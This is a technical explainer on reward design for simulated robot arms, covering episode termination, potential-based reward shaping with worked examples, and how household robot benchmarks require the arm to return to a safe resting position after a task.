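# Rewarding robots for ending in a safe configuration after a task succeeds

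## What a robot learns to do after its task is done

In reinforcement learning, a robot, usually a simulated one, learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many thousands of attempts a learning algorithm shifts its behaviour toward whatever earned higher totals. Engineers use this method to teach robot arms to grasp, push, open and place things, and the reward nearly always measures the task itself, such as how far the hand is from the object or whether the drawer is open. After the task is done, the robot still has a posture and a speed, it may be gripping something, and somebody may be about to reach past it. Its post-success behaviour is whatever it does between first meeting the success condition and when someone switches it off or gives it a new task. Many training set-ups teach the robot nothing about this period, and many evaluations stop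 before it begins.

### An arm, a cup and a shelf

In this example, a robot arm has to place a cup on a shelf. Perhaps twenty times a second, its software receives an observation, which might include the joint angles, the gripper opening and a camera image. The *policy* is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns the observation into the next movement. Each movement is followed by a *reward*, a single number that the designer defines. Here the reward is 1 on the step when the cup first stands on the shelf and 0 on every other step. An *episode* is one attempt, from one reset to the next.

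Training changes the policy so as to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a cup that reaches the shelf at step 40 gives a return of 0.99³⁹, about 0.68, counted from the start. At step 60 the figure is about 0.55. So the arm learns to be quick. Nothing in the sum depends on what the arm does after it has collected its 1.

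Most algorithms start learning before the whole sum is known. They keep an estimate v(s) of the return they expect from each state s. After a step that gives reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move v(s) toward r + γv(s′). The second term represents all the reward expected after that step, and it is the term that changes with how an episode ends.

### Ending at success, or at a time limit

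An episode can end because the arm has succeeded or because time has run out. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the manual for a standard programming interface to such environments, calls the first case *termination* and the second *truncation*. Termination includes any end that is part of the task itself, such as success, failure or a fall, while truncation is a cutoff imposed from outside the task, typically by a time limit. The learning target after truncation is r + γv(s′), but after termination the future term γv(s′) is dropped, leaving only r.

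Dropping that term assumes that nothing after the end of the episode matters. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the end of an episode as an absorbing state that gives zero reward for ever. If the cup episode terminates at success, the algorithm therefore values everything afterwards at exactly zero, whether the arm is at rest or still moving at full speed with its fingers round the cup. Training also excludes the steps that follow. If someone later runs the policy on a real robot and does not stop it at the right instant, the network receives observations unlike any in its training and still produces a movement, which depends on how the network happens to generalise.

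If the episode always runs to step 100, an arm that succeeds at step 40 trains on sixty further steps, and what it learns from them depends on the reward. If it receives the 1 only once, nothing it does in those steps affects its total reward, even sweeping the cup back off the shelf. If it receives 1 at every step while the cup stands there, it learns to leave the cup standing. But it receives the same reward whether it withdraws, hovers a centimetre from the rim or waves around beside the cup, so which of these it learns depends only on chance or some small penalty on effort. A per-step reward can even discourage letting go. If the success condition doesn't include the gripper, and releasing the cup occasionally topples it, an arm that keeps hold receives more reward on average.

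Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *AnyBody*, use both kinds of ending in one benchmark of simulated robots. In their pushing task, the episode ends as soon as the block crosses a line. In their reaching task, it runs for a fixed time, and the robot earns 1 for each step its hand spends close to the target, so that it learns to stay there. They explain that a hand that reaches its target accurately often still has some velocity and cannot stop at once. In these longer episodes, rewards rose sharply once robots learned to stay at the goal, which made the value estimates unstable. Compressing the returns onto a logarithmic scale and updating the value network more slowly raised one network's average reaching score on a simple arm from 8.83 to 32.84. Because the two endings are used in different tasks, the benchmark does not measure the effect of continuing an episode after success.

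Even then, a time limit does not solve the problem, because the limit can become an ending after which no reward counts. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper to cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time, with the remaining time among its inputs. It learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, a "photo finish" that would have ended in a fall had the simulation continued. When they instead treated the limit as a truncation and kept the term for future reward, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million. Older training code often recorded both kinds of ending with the same "done" signal. For the cup arm, that mistake moves the point of indifference from step 40 to step 100, and an arm that can tell step 100 is near has no reason to be careful there.

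### What counts as a safe configuration

A safe configuration is a posture and state of motion in which someone can leave the robot unattended without harm to people, objects or the robot. For the cup arm, this means the gripper is open and empty, the joints are at rest, and the hand is far enough back that a small jolt would not knock it into the cup. The arm should also be out of the space where people move and keep its posture if the power fails. A long arm stretched over a shelf may sag when its motors lose current, unless brakes hold it.

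The required final state depends on the task. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), a household robot runs separate skills one after another. Its picking skill ends with the object in the gripper and the hand within 15 centimetres of a resting position, while its placing skill ends near the same position with the gripper empty. An empty gripper at the end of a pick would mean the robot had dropped the object. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) also sets different requirements for a robot hand. The hand must have released the object by the end of a grasping task, which finishes with the object set in position, but must still be holding it at the end of a pouring task.

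Stillness is the closest thing to a common element among safe configurations. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement, and argues that a robot without a task should keep still by default. That is a sound default, but stillness is not enough to define a safe configuration, since an arm that halts with a full cup above somebody's hand is also still. A standing humanoid is a harder case because it has to keep working its motors to stay upright and falls if the power is cut.

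The objects have to come to rest as well. An arm that withdraws as soon as the task succeeds may leave behind a cup that is about to tip. *RoboLineage* (2026) reports that many tasks fail after the last command because the drawer rebounds, or the object slides once the gripper lets go. Its system therefore waits for a settling interval after a release before recording evidence of the final state.

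### Knowing that the task is done

A policy gives the same response to the same observation. If the cup arm observes only its own joints and gripper, then its observation at the shelf with an empty gripper is the same whether the cup is on the shelf or on the floor. It should withdraw in the first case and look for the cup in the second, but it will learn one compromise for both, and increasing the reward for withdrawing will not fix this. The problem is easy to overlook because the program that computes the reward in a simulation usually has the cup's position, so a designer can write a reward that depends on success even when the policy's observations don't show whether the task has succeeded.

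A toy problem from Pardo and colleagues isolates the effect. An agent starts in state A, where staying put gives no reward. It can jump to state B for a reward of 1, but B has no exit and gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the very last step. An agent learns this if it can see the remaining time. Otherwise it cannot tell which step is last, and its best policy in any episode longer than one step is never to jump. The cup arm similarly cannot tell whether its task is done unless its input includes a view of the shelf, a memory of what it did, or a signal from a success detector, the rule or model that decides whether the task is complete.

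Crude signals can make a robot mistake failure for success. The household robot's placing skill stops when the robot senses that its gripper is empty and near the resting position, so it would also stop if the arm had dropped its object on the way and then returned. Learned policies also do not reliably notice whether their actions worked. In one case from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a policy failed to grasp a bowl but still moved its empty gripper along the route to the plate. Better vision and language do not remove the problem. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) sorted 63 failed episodes by cause, and in 25 of them the model had declared the task complete before the simulator registered success.

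### What success rates leave out

Published success rates seldom show what a robot does after its task is done, because most depend only on whether it succeeds at least once in an episode. Under the official rules in *Evaluation* for Metaworld, a widely used suite of simulated arm tasks, an agent succeeds if the success signal comes on at any point in the episode, and the evaluation loop stops there. In the manual for RLinf, a framework for training robot policies, *Logs and Results* likewise defines the task success rate as the share of episodes with at least one success.

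In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress from video, and used those estimates as the only reward for robots learning 40 tasks from scratch. Evaluation episodes ran for a fixed number of steps, and an episode succeeded if the success condition held at any step. They state that a transient success, such as briefly lifting an object, counts, and that earlier work follows the same convention. On their real arms, picking up a can meant lifting it visibly off the table at any point, so a can that fell straight back would pass. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the tasks. This is good evidence that the video model can teach a robot to reach the goal, which is what they set out to test, but it doesn't show how many of those robots would have stayed there.

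In *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses which policy to run next. The policies learn from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, but how success is measured still matters. In one group of tests, the researchers intended a goal to count only if it held for 300 steps, or fifteen seconds, but the program running the episodes stopped each one at the first step that satisfied the goal. All 173 successful episodes in which a language model chose the policies, across that group and a set of new skill combinations, therefore ended after a single satisfied step. In one, the task was to store a block in a drawer and leave the drawer open. The robot received credit while the block was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second, fast enough to cover some eight centimetres in one control step. This episode came from a reduced version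 of the system, without the stage that tests each skill in advance, and the researchers did not evaluate whether the block stayed where it landed.

Some benchmarks have stricter criteria for success. *ManiSkill* (2021) required a drawer to be open to 90% of its range and then stay still for a period. ManiSkill's current evaluation procedure, described in its *Setup*, lets episodes continue after success and records both success at any point and success at the final step. The difference between the two shows how often a robot achieved its goal but no longer met it at the end.

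Checking only the final step can also mislead. When Jiang and colleagues tested a skill that turns a peg ready for insertion, all twelve runs met the success criterion between steps 347 and 384 but no longer met it at the final check, at step 570. The skill scored 0 out of 12, and the language model that read the resulting report avoided the policy. The policy would have been useful, because the next skill could have taken over before the criterion was lost. It makes sense to judge a skill by its final step when a person will then walk away from the robot, but not when another skill is waiting to start.

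Neither figure measures the state of the arm. If a cup is standing on the shelf at step 100, the run counts as a success at the end even if the gripper is still holding the cup. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) is slightly stricter for real robots, since its placing tasks require the object to be stable and the robot to have let go of it. But the run stops as soon as a human evaluator judges that this has happened, when the open gripper is presumably still beside the object.

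Designers have three remedies. They can add an end-state reward, which pays the robot for reaching or holding a safe configuration after success. The form of this reward matters because one well-known form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions. They can also tighten the success condition, so that the cup counts as placed only when the gripper is open and the arm is back at rest, but the arm will then succeed by chance less often while exploring. Or they can leave the learned policy as it is and switch to a hand-written safe-state controller when a success detector fires, though the detector's timing limits how well this works.

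## A worked example of when the added reward changes the best policy

A small version of the cup task is enough to show, by hand, when an end-state reward makes a robot retreat. The arm has just set the cup on the shelf and collected its task reward. Home, its safe configuration, is five moves away. Each move costs 0.01, a small penalty on effort, while standing still costs nothing, and the discount factor is 0.95. These numbers are invented, but the way they combine is general. Counted from the moment of placement, the return from going home is

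−0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴) ≈ −0.045

and the return from freezing beside the cup is 0. Freezing is therefore the best policy, and an algorithm that learns well will find it.

Suppose the designer adds a one-off bonus B, which the arm receives with its fifth move. Four steps of discounting reduce it to about 0.815B, so going home is better than freezing only if 0.815B exceeds 0.045, or B exceeds about 0.056. Freezing is therefore still optimal with a bonus of 0.05, but going home is optimal with 0.06. If home were ten moves away, the threshold would more than double, to about 0.127, because the arm is penalized for more moves and waits longer for the bonus.

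The program that computes the reward must record whether it has already given the 0.06 bonus. If it gave the bonus on every arrival, the arm could leave home and return indefinitely, gaining 0.06 each time for two moves with a total penalty of 0.02. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered a similar loop in 1998, when they trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

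### Gains and losses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that makes such loops worthless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any function of the state. On each step from s to s′ the learner then receives, on top of the task reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

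The added reward, F, is positive when the robot moves to a state of much higher potential and negative when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

The reason shows up when the added rewards are summed over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting:

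[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). Every potential in the middle cancels in the same way, so the sum *telescopes*. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a physical potential, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the path. The total added reward depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps. The policy does not affect the first state. In an endless episode, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy's return from a given start then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

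For the cup arm, let Φ be 1 at home and 0 everywhere else. The first four moves of the retreat earn no shaping reward. The fifth earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, which is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, at the moment of placement. Each later step at home earns 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05. Over an endless run, these losses total −1 at the time of arrival, or about −0.774 at the moment of placement. The gain and the losses cancel exactly, so going home is still worth −0.045 and freezing is still better. Raising Φ at home to 100 would multiply the gain and the losses by 100, so they would still cancel. Leaving home again would stop the per-step losses, but the move out would earn −1.

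Klassen also goes through a proof that works action by action. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected reward for that step plus γ times the best Q* in the next state, s′. If we subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right, we get the same equation for the shaped task, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state remains best, and by the same margin.

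Strict potential-based shaping can help a learner find the best policy sooner, but it cannot make a retreat optimal if the retreat was not optimal before. Müller and Kudenko (2025) similarly point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it. An end-state reward that makes an arm retreat instead of freezing has therefore changed the objective. The designer usually wants this change, since the task reward left out something that matters. But no theorem then rules out side effects, so the designer has to look for them.

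A partial exception arises when moves carry no penalty. Freezing and retreating then have equal returns. Shaping keeps them equal but may still influence which one the learner settles on. A designer can hardly rely on that, since even the smallest effort penalty would break the tie in favour of freezing.

The classical results also don't guarantee that shaping speeds up learning. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that they establish only when shaping leaves the solution unchanged. Müller and Kudenko show that learning speed can depend heavily on the learner's initial estimates, which the theorem does not address. They trained a learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best guidance available. When the initial estimates were all 0.01,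 it learned quickly. When they were all 1 or all −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

### What is left when the episode ends

Most training episodes are finite, so the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish. Suppose the cup arm's episode stops 60 steps after placement and the algorithm assumes no reward comes after that. An arm that goes straight home and stays there gains 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046 from the shaping and loses 0.045 to movement penalties, so it scores slightly higher than an arm that freezes. With 61 steps, the gain falls to 0.044 and freezing is better again. The shaping can therefore change the best policy without the designer intending it, depending on the time limit.

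An arm that can observe the remaining time does better by waiting beside the shelf for 55 steps and going home in the last five. The leftover is the same, but discounting reduces the penalty for the moves to about 0.003. This late retreat is better than freezing, however long the episode is. The leftover term therefore brings the arm home, but only just before the end, much as Pardo and colleagues' hopper lunged at the last moment.

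Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to this term. In his example, a learner can enter one of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the second is better. From a state with potential 0, shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second worth 100 + 10γ, so the learner wrongly chooses the first for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

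His remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step is then −Φ(s_{T−1}), which cancels the shaping reward accumulated so far. For an arm standing at home, the final step's shaping reward is −1 instead of −0.05, and the total is zero. The home posture can keep its potential of 1 when an episode passes through it without ending. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but found that this does not work. The shaping rewards would still add up to γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}), so the cup arm could collect the extra reward by getting home one step sooner.

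Grześ applies the condition to episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is correct when the algorithm counts no reward after the time limit. If the algorithm instead treats the limit as a truncation and adds its estimate v(s′) of future reward, the potential should keep its usual value on the last step. The shaped value of a state is its ordinary value minus Φ, so v(s′) already subtracts the potential, and setting the potential to zero would subtract it twice. A designer who wants strict shaping therefore has to know how the training code handles time limits. Bahrpeyma adds that a learned potential is not guaranteed to be zero at terminal states, so the designer must set it to zero there explicitly.

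Under some conditions the leftover is harmless. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) proved that in goal-reaching tasks it does not change the order of policies that reach the goal within the time limit. With a single goal state, every successful episode ends at the same potential, so the leftover scales up all their returns by the same factor. This reasoning does not apply to the cup arm, whose successful episodes may end at the shelf, with potential 0, or at home, with potential 1. For other tasks, they show that a long enough episode preserves the best policy, and that the necessary length depends on the gap between the best policy and the second-best. The cup arm's limit of 60 steps is an example of this if the choice is between going home at once and never going.

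Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, deliberately did not set the final potential to zero. Setting it to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same total reward, however close it came, and they wanted a lasting incentive to explore near the goal. To avoid ending up with the wrong policy, they ran two learners on the same experience. One learned from the shaped reward and chose the actions, while the other learned from the original reward and supplied the final policy. With an end-state reward, the second learner would learn to freeze instead of retreating, so a designer who wants the retreat has to keep the policy that the altered reward produces.

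### Progress rewards

A progress reward is the change in some measure Φ since the last step, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), such as how much closer to home the arm has moved. It closely resembles potential-based shaping, but it omits the γ, and designers seldom set the final potential to zero. Without discounting, these rewards sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), the net improvement over the episode. The leftover term, Φ(s_T), rewards the arm for ending at home.

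The missing γ also matters. In the five-move example, with Φ again 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, the arm receives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 for each step it stays, whereas strict shaping would give it −0.05 for each of those steps. Discounted to the moment of placement, the arrival reward is worth 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815, so going home is worth about 0.77 after movement penalties, even in an endless episode. The progress reward therefore works like a one-off bonus, except that the arm loses 1 if it leaves home and only regains that 1 if it returns, so it can't gain by going in and out. With a one-off bonus, only the movement penalty keeps the arm at home once it has collected the bonus.

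The best-known robot experiment with rewards of this kind is about running rather than retreating. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds, as described in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They compared a baseline reward with two extensions. One added a direct reward at every step for an upright trunk, a body height near 0.60 metres and well-placed leg joints. The other added a reward for changes in the same measures. They first used the proper discounted form for this second reward, but it could make learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term, which made it a progress reward. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee.

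The formula may explain the instability. Müller and Kudenko show that when the potential is positive, an improvement of δ earns a negative added reward if δ is less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. Jeon and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 for the rest of the training, which makes the added reward negative for any improvement of less than about 1% in one step. Their controller took 100 steps a second, so many real improvements would have been smaller than that.

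Over ten training runs for each reward, the progress version learned only slightly faster than the others, but its variance between runs was about half as large, at 0.95 compared with 1.91 for the direct rewards and 2.03 for the baseline alone. The progress version was also much less sensitive to its weights. When the researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, large direct rewards made the robot run worse in order to hold the posture, while the progress rewards had this effect to a much smaller degree.

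The body heights are the most informative result for a robot that has to end in a particular posture. The humanoid ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct reward, almost exactly on target, and at 0.639 metres with the progress reward. The researchers count this in favour of the progress reward, since the target height was only a hint about how to run well. But when a robot has to end in a safe configuration, the posture is the goal, so a reward that controls it loosely could be a poor choice. The comparison is indirect, because nothing in the running task depended on the state in which an episode ended.

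### Hurrying, and never starting

So far the cup has already been on the shelf, but an end-state reward can also change how the robot does the task. In this example, the robot starts at home and has 50 steps, with no discounting and no penalty for moving. Placing the cup earns 1. The robot can place it carefully, which takes 10 steps and succeeds 98% of the time, or hastily, which takes 6 steps and succeeds 92% of the time. Going home afterwards takes 5 steps. With the task reward alone, the expected reward is 0.98 for careful placement and 0.92 for hasty placement.

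The designer now adds a reward of 0.1 for each step the robot spends at home, gated so that it applies only when the cup is on the shelf. The careful robot gets home with 35 steps left and expects 0.98 × (1 + 3.5) = 4.41. The hasty robot gets home with 39 steps left and expects 0.92 × (1 + 3.9) = 4.51. The hasty policy is now better, although it fails four times as often. The designer added the reward to make the robot withdraw, but it also trains the robot to rush the placement. A gated one-off bonus of 1 does not have this effect, because the careful robot then expects 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 and the hasty robot 0.92 × 2 = 1.84.

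Removing the gate makes the problem worse, because the robot then earns 0.1 for every step at home, whatever has happened to the cup. A careful placement followed by a retreat is worth 0.98 + 3.5 = 4.48, and a hasty one is worth 0.92 + 3.9 = 4.82. But the robot starts at home, so the best policy is never to move, which earns 50 × 0.1 = 5.0 and leaves the cup where it is.

The table gives the expected total for each plan. The two shaping rows use a potential of 1 at home and 0 elsewhere.

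| Added reward | Careful, then home | Careful, then stays at shelf | Hasty, then home | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Strict potential-based shaping | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −1.00 |
| Progress, no gate | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.92 | 0 |
| One-off bonus of 1, gated | 1.96 | 0.98 | 1.84 | 0 |
| 0.1 per step, gated | 4.41 | 0.98 | 4.51 | 0 |
| 0.1 per step, no gate | 4.48 | 0.98 | 4.82 | 5.00 |

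Strict shaping subtracts 1 from every plan's return, so their order doesn't change, and going home still ties with staying at the shelf. The ungated progress reward breaks that tie in favour of going home, and careful plans still score higher than hasty ones. It could still cause trouble early in training, because a robot that has learned to place the cup but not yet to come back has an expected return of −0.02, slightly less than one that has learned nothing and stands still.

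The size of the per-step reward determines which of these effects appears. With the gate, rushing becomes better than moving carefully once the reward exceeds about 0.038 per step. Without the gate, this happens at 0.015, because the robot still receives the reward for being at home after a failed placement. Above about 0.084, never moving becomes the best policy. Episode length also matters, but only with the gate. At 0.1 per step, moving carefully is again better than rushing in episodes of 67 steps or more, because a robot that drops the cup loses the reward for more steps. Without the gate, a longer episode adds the same amount to every plan that ends at home, so never moving is still the best policy at this reward.

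A one-off bonus is safer in this respect, but it can also alter how the robot does the task. Suppose the careful placement leaves the hand so deep in the shelf that the robot fails to get home one time in five, while the hasty placement always leaves a clear way out. With a gated bonus of 1, the careful placement is then worth 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 1.76, less than the 1.84 for the hasty one. Some designers would welcome a robot that places the cup where it can withdraw easily, but that robot would also drop more cups. A one-off bonus needs the gate too, because without it a robot that starts at home may collect the bonus before it has touched the cup, and then has no reward left to earn by returning.

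Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in general terms in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. A one-time bonus does not accumulate but can still change which behaviour the learner prefers, while per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. If the cup episode ended as soon as the arm had been home and motionless for five steps, an arm that came to rest would collect 0.5 from the gated reward of 0.1 per step. An arm that kept one joint twitching until the time limit would collect 3.5, so the reward would train the robot to keep moving slightly instead of settling into the safe configuration.

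Wang and colleagues make this point from theory and did not test it separately, but their experiments produced related failures. They had language models write reward functions, mainly for simulated grid puzzles, and one of the two most common faults was that the added rewards accumulated. None of the rewards had the guarantee of potential-based shaping, but some were still very useful. In a puzzle that requires finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, learners succeeded 2.3% of the time without added rewards and 97.6% after the language model revised its reward function using feedback from short training runs. Giving up the guarantee can therefore be worthwhile if someone checks which behaviour the new reward favours.

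One way to avoid most of the side effects in the cup example is to put the gate inside the potential. Φ is then 1 when the cup is on the shelf *and* the arm is at home, and 0 otherwise, and the added reward is the undiscounted change in Φ. The robot starts with a potential of 0, so standing still earns nothing. The careful policy is worth 1.96 and the hasty one 1.84, as with the one-off bonus. If the arm later leaves home or the cup falls, the robot loses the added 1. The scheme needs a success detector that can tell when the cup has fallen, and because the potential jumps from 0 to 1, it gives the learner no guidance during the five moves home. The robot also gets the same total reward for withdrawing at step 11 as at step 45, unless later rewards count for less.

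## Household robot arms that must return to rest

A family of simulated household benchmarks trains robots with a gated progress reward and a one-off bonus, much like those in the cup example, and counts a task as successful only if the arm also returns to rest. *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) introduced a fast simulator of furnished apartments and three chores, such as putting five objects back where they belong. The robot is a simulated Fetch, which has a wheeled base and a seven-joint arm with a two-fingered gripper. Separate policies, called *skills*, handle picking, placing, opening, closing and navigating, and a task planner puts them in order.

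A pick counts only if the arm returns to a known resting position with the object still in the gripper. The robot has 200 steps and fails if its total collision force over the episode passes 5,000 newtons. The simulator simplifies grasping. If the hand is within 15 centimetres of an object when the policy commands a grasp, the object snaps into the gripper, and later commands to release it have no effect.

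The stated reason for returning the arm to rest is smoother transitions between skills, not safety. Skills trained separately often fail at the hand-off because one leaves the robot in a state from which the next cannot start. If every arm skill ends in the same position, the next one faces a narrower range of starting states. The robot can also use the resting position as a signal to stop, since it can work out where its hand is from its joint sensors alone. The navigation skill has no such signal, so it must learn a stop action. In a test with one training run per version, having to learn this action lowered the skill's success rate by 20%.

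The resting position therefore only partly matches a safe configuration. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, which builds on the same benchmark, the hand rests half a metre in front of the base and a metre above the floor, about waist height for an adult, and after a pick it is holding an object. A designer concerned about people walking past would probably choose a more compact posture, but could train the robot to reach it in the same way.

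### The place reward, term by term

The reward for placing an object in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* has nine terms.

| Reward | When the robot receives it |
|---|---|
| +4 per metre | The object moves closer to its goal while the robot holds it |
| +1 | The robot releases the object within 15 cm of the goal |
| +4 per metre | The hand moves closer to rest after the release |
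| +2.5 | Success: object within 15 cm of its goal, gripper empty, hand within 5 cm of rest |
| −0.001 per newton, at most −0.2 | Each step with a collision |
| −1 | Total collision force passes 7,500 newtons |
| −1 | The robot releases the object more than 15 cm from the goal |
| −1 | The object slides out of the gripper |
| −0.002 | Every step |

The third row is a progress reward for returning to rest, which the robot can earn only after it releases the object. Suppose the goal is 80 centimetres from the resting position and the whole job takes 100 steps without collisions. Before discounting, the robot earns 3.2 for carrying the object, 1 for releasing it, about 3.2 for coming back and 2.5 for success, minus 0.2 for time, or about 9.7 in total. A robot that releases the object and then freezes until step 200 earns 3.8. More than half of the available reward therefore comes after the release.

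The other rules close the obvious loopholes. Moving the hand out and back gains nothing, because the progress terms cancel. The robot cannot pick the object up and place it a second time, because the simulator disables grasping after the release. Releasing the object too far from the goal ends the episode, so the robot can earn the return reward only after a correct placement. But if the object later rolls away, the robot still earns 3.2 for coming back and loses only the 2.5 for success. The reward for opening a drawer is stricter, since the return counts only while the drawer is open, and the episode fails if the drawer closes again.

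The place reward that Szot and colleagues printed for the original benchmark uses different weights and penalties. More importantly, it rewards progress towards rest while the robot is still holding the object as well as after release, at the same 20 points per metre as progress towards the goal. If the goal lies straight out from the resting position, these two terms cancel as the arm moves towards it, and the robot gets no guidance on the way out. The inclusion of the rest term while the robot is holding the object may be a misprint. The 2022 work leaves it out, and its version of the original method completed 57.4% of chores in familiar apartment layouts, where the original had completed almost none. However, the 2022 work also changed other parts of the reward and used repaired furniture models, different observations and actions, and a better training scheme, so the gain cannot be credited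 to leaving out that term.

The next version of the Habitat platform, in which the robot shares a home with simulated people, kept a reward for retracting the arm after both picking and placing. This reward is 1 point per metre, compared with 10 points for a successful placement. Pulling the hand back by half a metre therefore earns a twentieth of the success bonus, compared with four fifths in the 2022 reward, so the incentive to return comes mostly from the success condition.

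### What the success condition adds

In these benchmarks, a training episode for an arm skill ends when the skill succeeds. If success required only that the object be in place, the episode would end at the release, before the robot could earn the reward for returning. Including the resting position in the success condition keeps the episode going until the arm is back, so the reward ignores only what happens after the robot has withdrawn. The 2022 work also corrected its training code to treat the time limit as a truncation, so if the arm is still on its way back at step 200, training does not assign zero value to the rest of the movement.

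Making the return to rest a condition of success also changes which policies count as good. With a reward term alone, a robot that places the object and leaves its arm on the shelf earns less reward than one that withdraws its arm, but has the same success rate. Researchers often use the success rate to choose which saved version of a policy to keep. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) rebuilt the household benchmark with realistic grasping and selected their policies this way, so returning to rest directly affected which policies they kept.

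Finally, the object must still be in place when the arm returns to rest, not just when the gripper opens. Shukla and colleagues sorted every test episode by outcome. In 5.9% of placing episodes in the tidying chore, run in apartments from the training set, the object reached its goal but rolled or fell away before the arm was at rest. A test that stopped when the object first touched the goal would have counted these as successes. In another 3.6%, the robot brought the object to the goal but never let go. Only 0.2% failed because the arm was too slow to return. By contrast, when the task was closing a drawer, the policy failed in 11.2% of episodes, and the most common cause, at 4.2%, was that the drawer was shut but the arm had not come to rest in time.

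A reward for returning to rest does not help a robot that never lets go of the object. The 2022 work also trained a single policy to do whole chores, using the same rewards in sequence. The policy learned to carry objects to their goals but never to release them, so the researchers forced the gripper open at the end of each test. They suspect that exploration was the problem, because placing comes last and every stage between picking and placing requires the robot to hold on.

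When the robot runs without access to the simulator's internal state, it cannot check directly whether a drawer is open. The skills for opening and closing therefore stop when the hand returns to within 15 centimetres of rest after moving at least 30 centimetres away. Without the 30-centimetre requirement, they would stop immediately, because the hand starts and finishes in the same position.

Szot and colleagues require the arm to return to its resting position for individual skills, but not for whole chores. They count a chore as successful when every object is within 15 centimetres of its goal, whatever the arm is doing, and apply no collision limit. A robot could place the last object, leave its arm stretched across the table and still receive full credit.

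### Coming to rest and staying there

The two earlier benchmarks check only the position of the hand. A seven-joint arm can therefore pass with its elbow in many different places, or while its hand is moving through the resting position at speed. In the 2022 system, the robot learns to bring its hand back, but its posture is set by a scripted reset. After each skill, an ordinary motor controller drives all the joints to stored angles.

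Shukla and colleagues put posture and stillness into the success condition itself. A placement succeeds when all of the following hold:

- the robot has released the object, which is within 15 cm of its goal;
- the hand is within 5 cm of its resting position, and every arm joint is within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of its resting angle;
- the torso, which can move up and down, is within 0.01 of its resting value;
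- no arm joint is turning faster than 0.2 radians per second, and the base is almost stationary;
- the total collision force is no more than 7,500 newtons.

For picking, the joints may be up to 0.6 radians from their resting angles, there is no torso condition, and the force limit is 5,000 newtons. Opening and closing have a limit of 10,000 newtons, which the researchers added for safety because the original benchmark had none.

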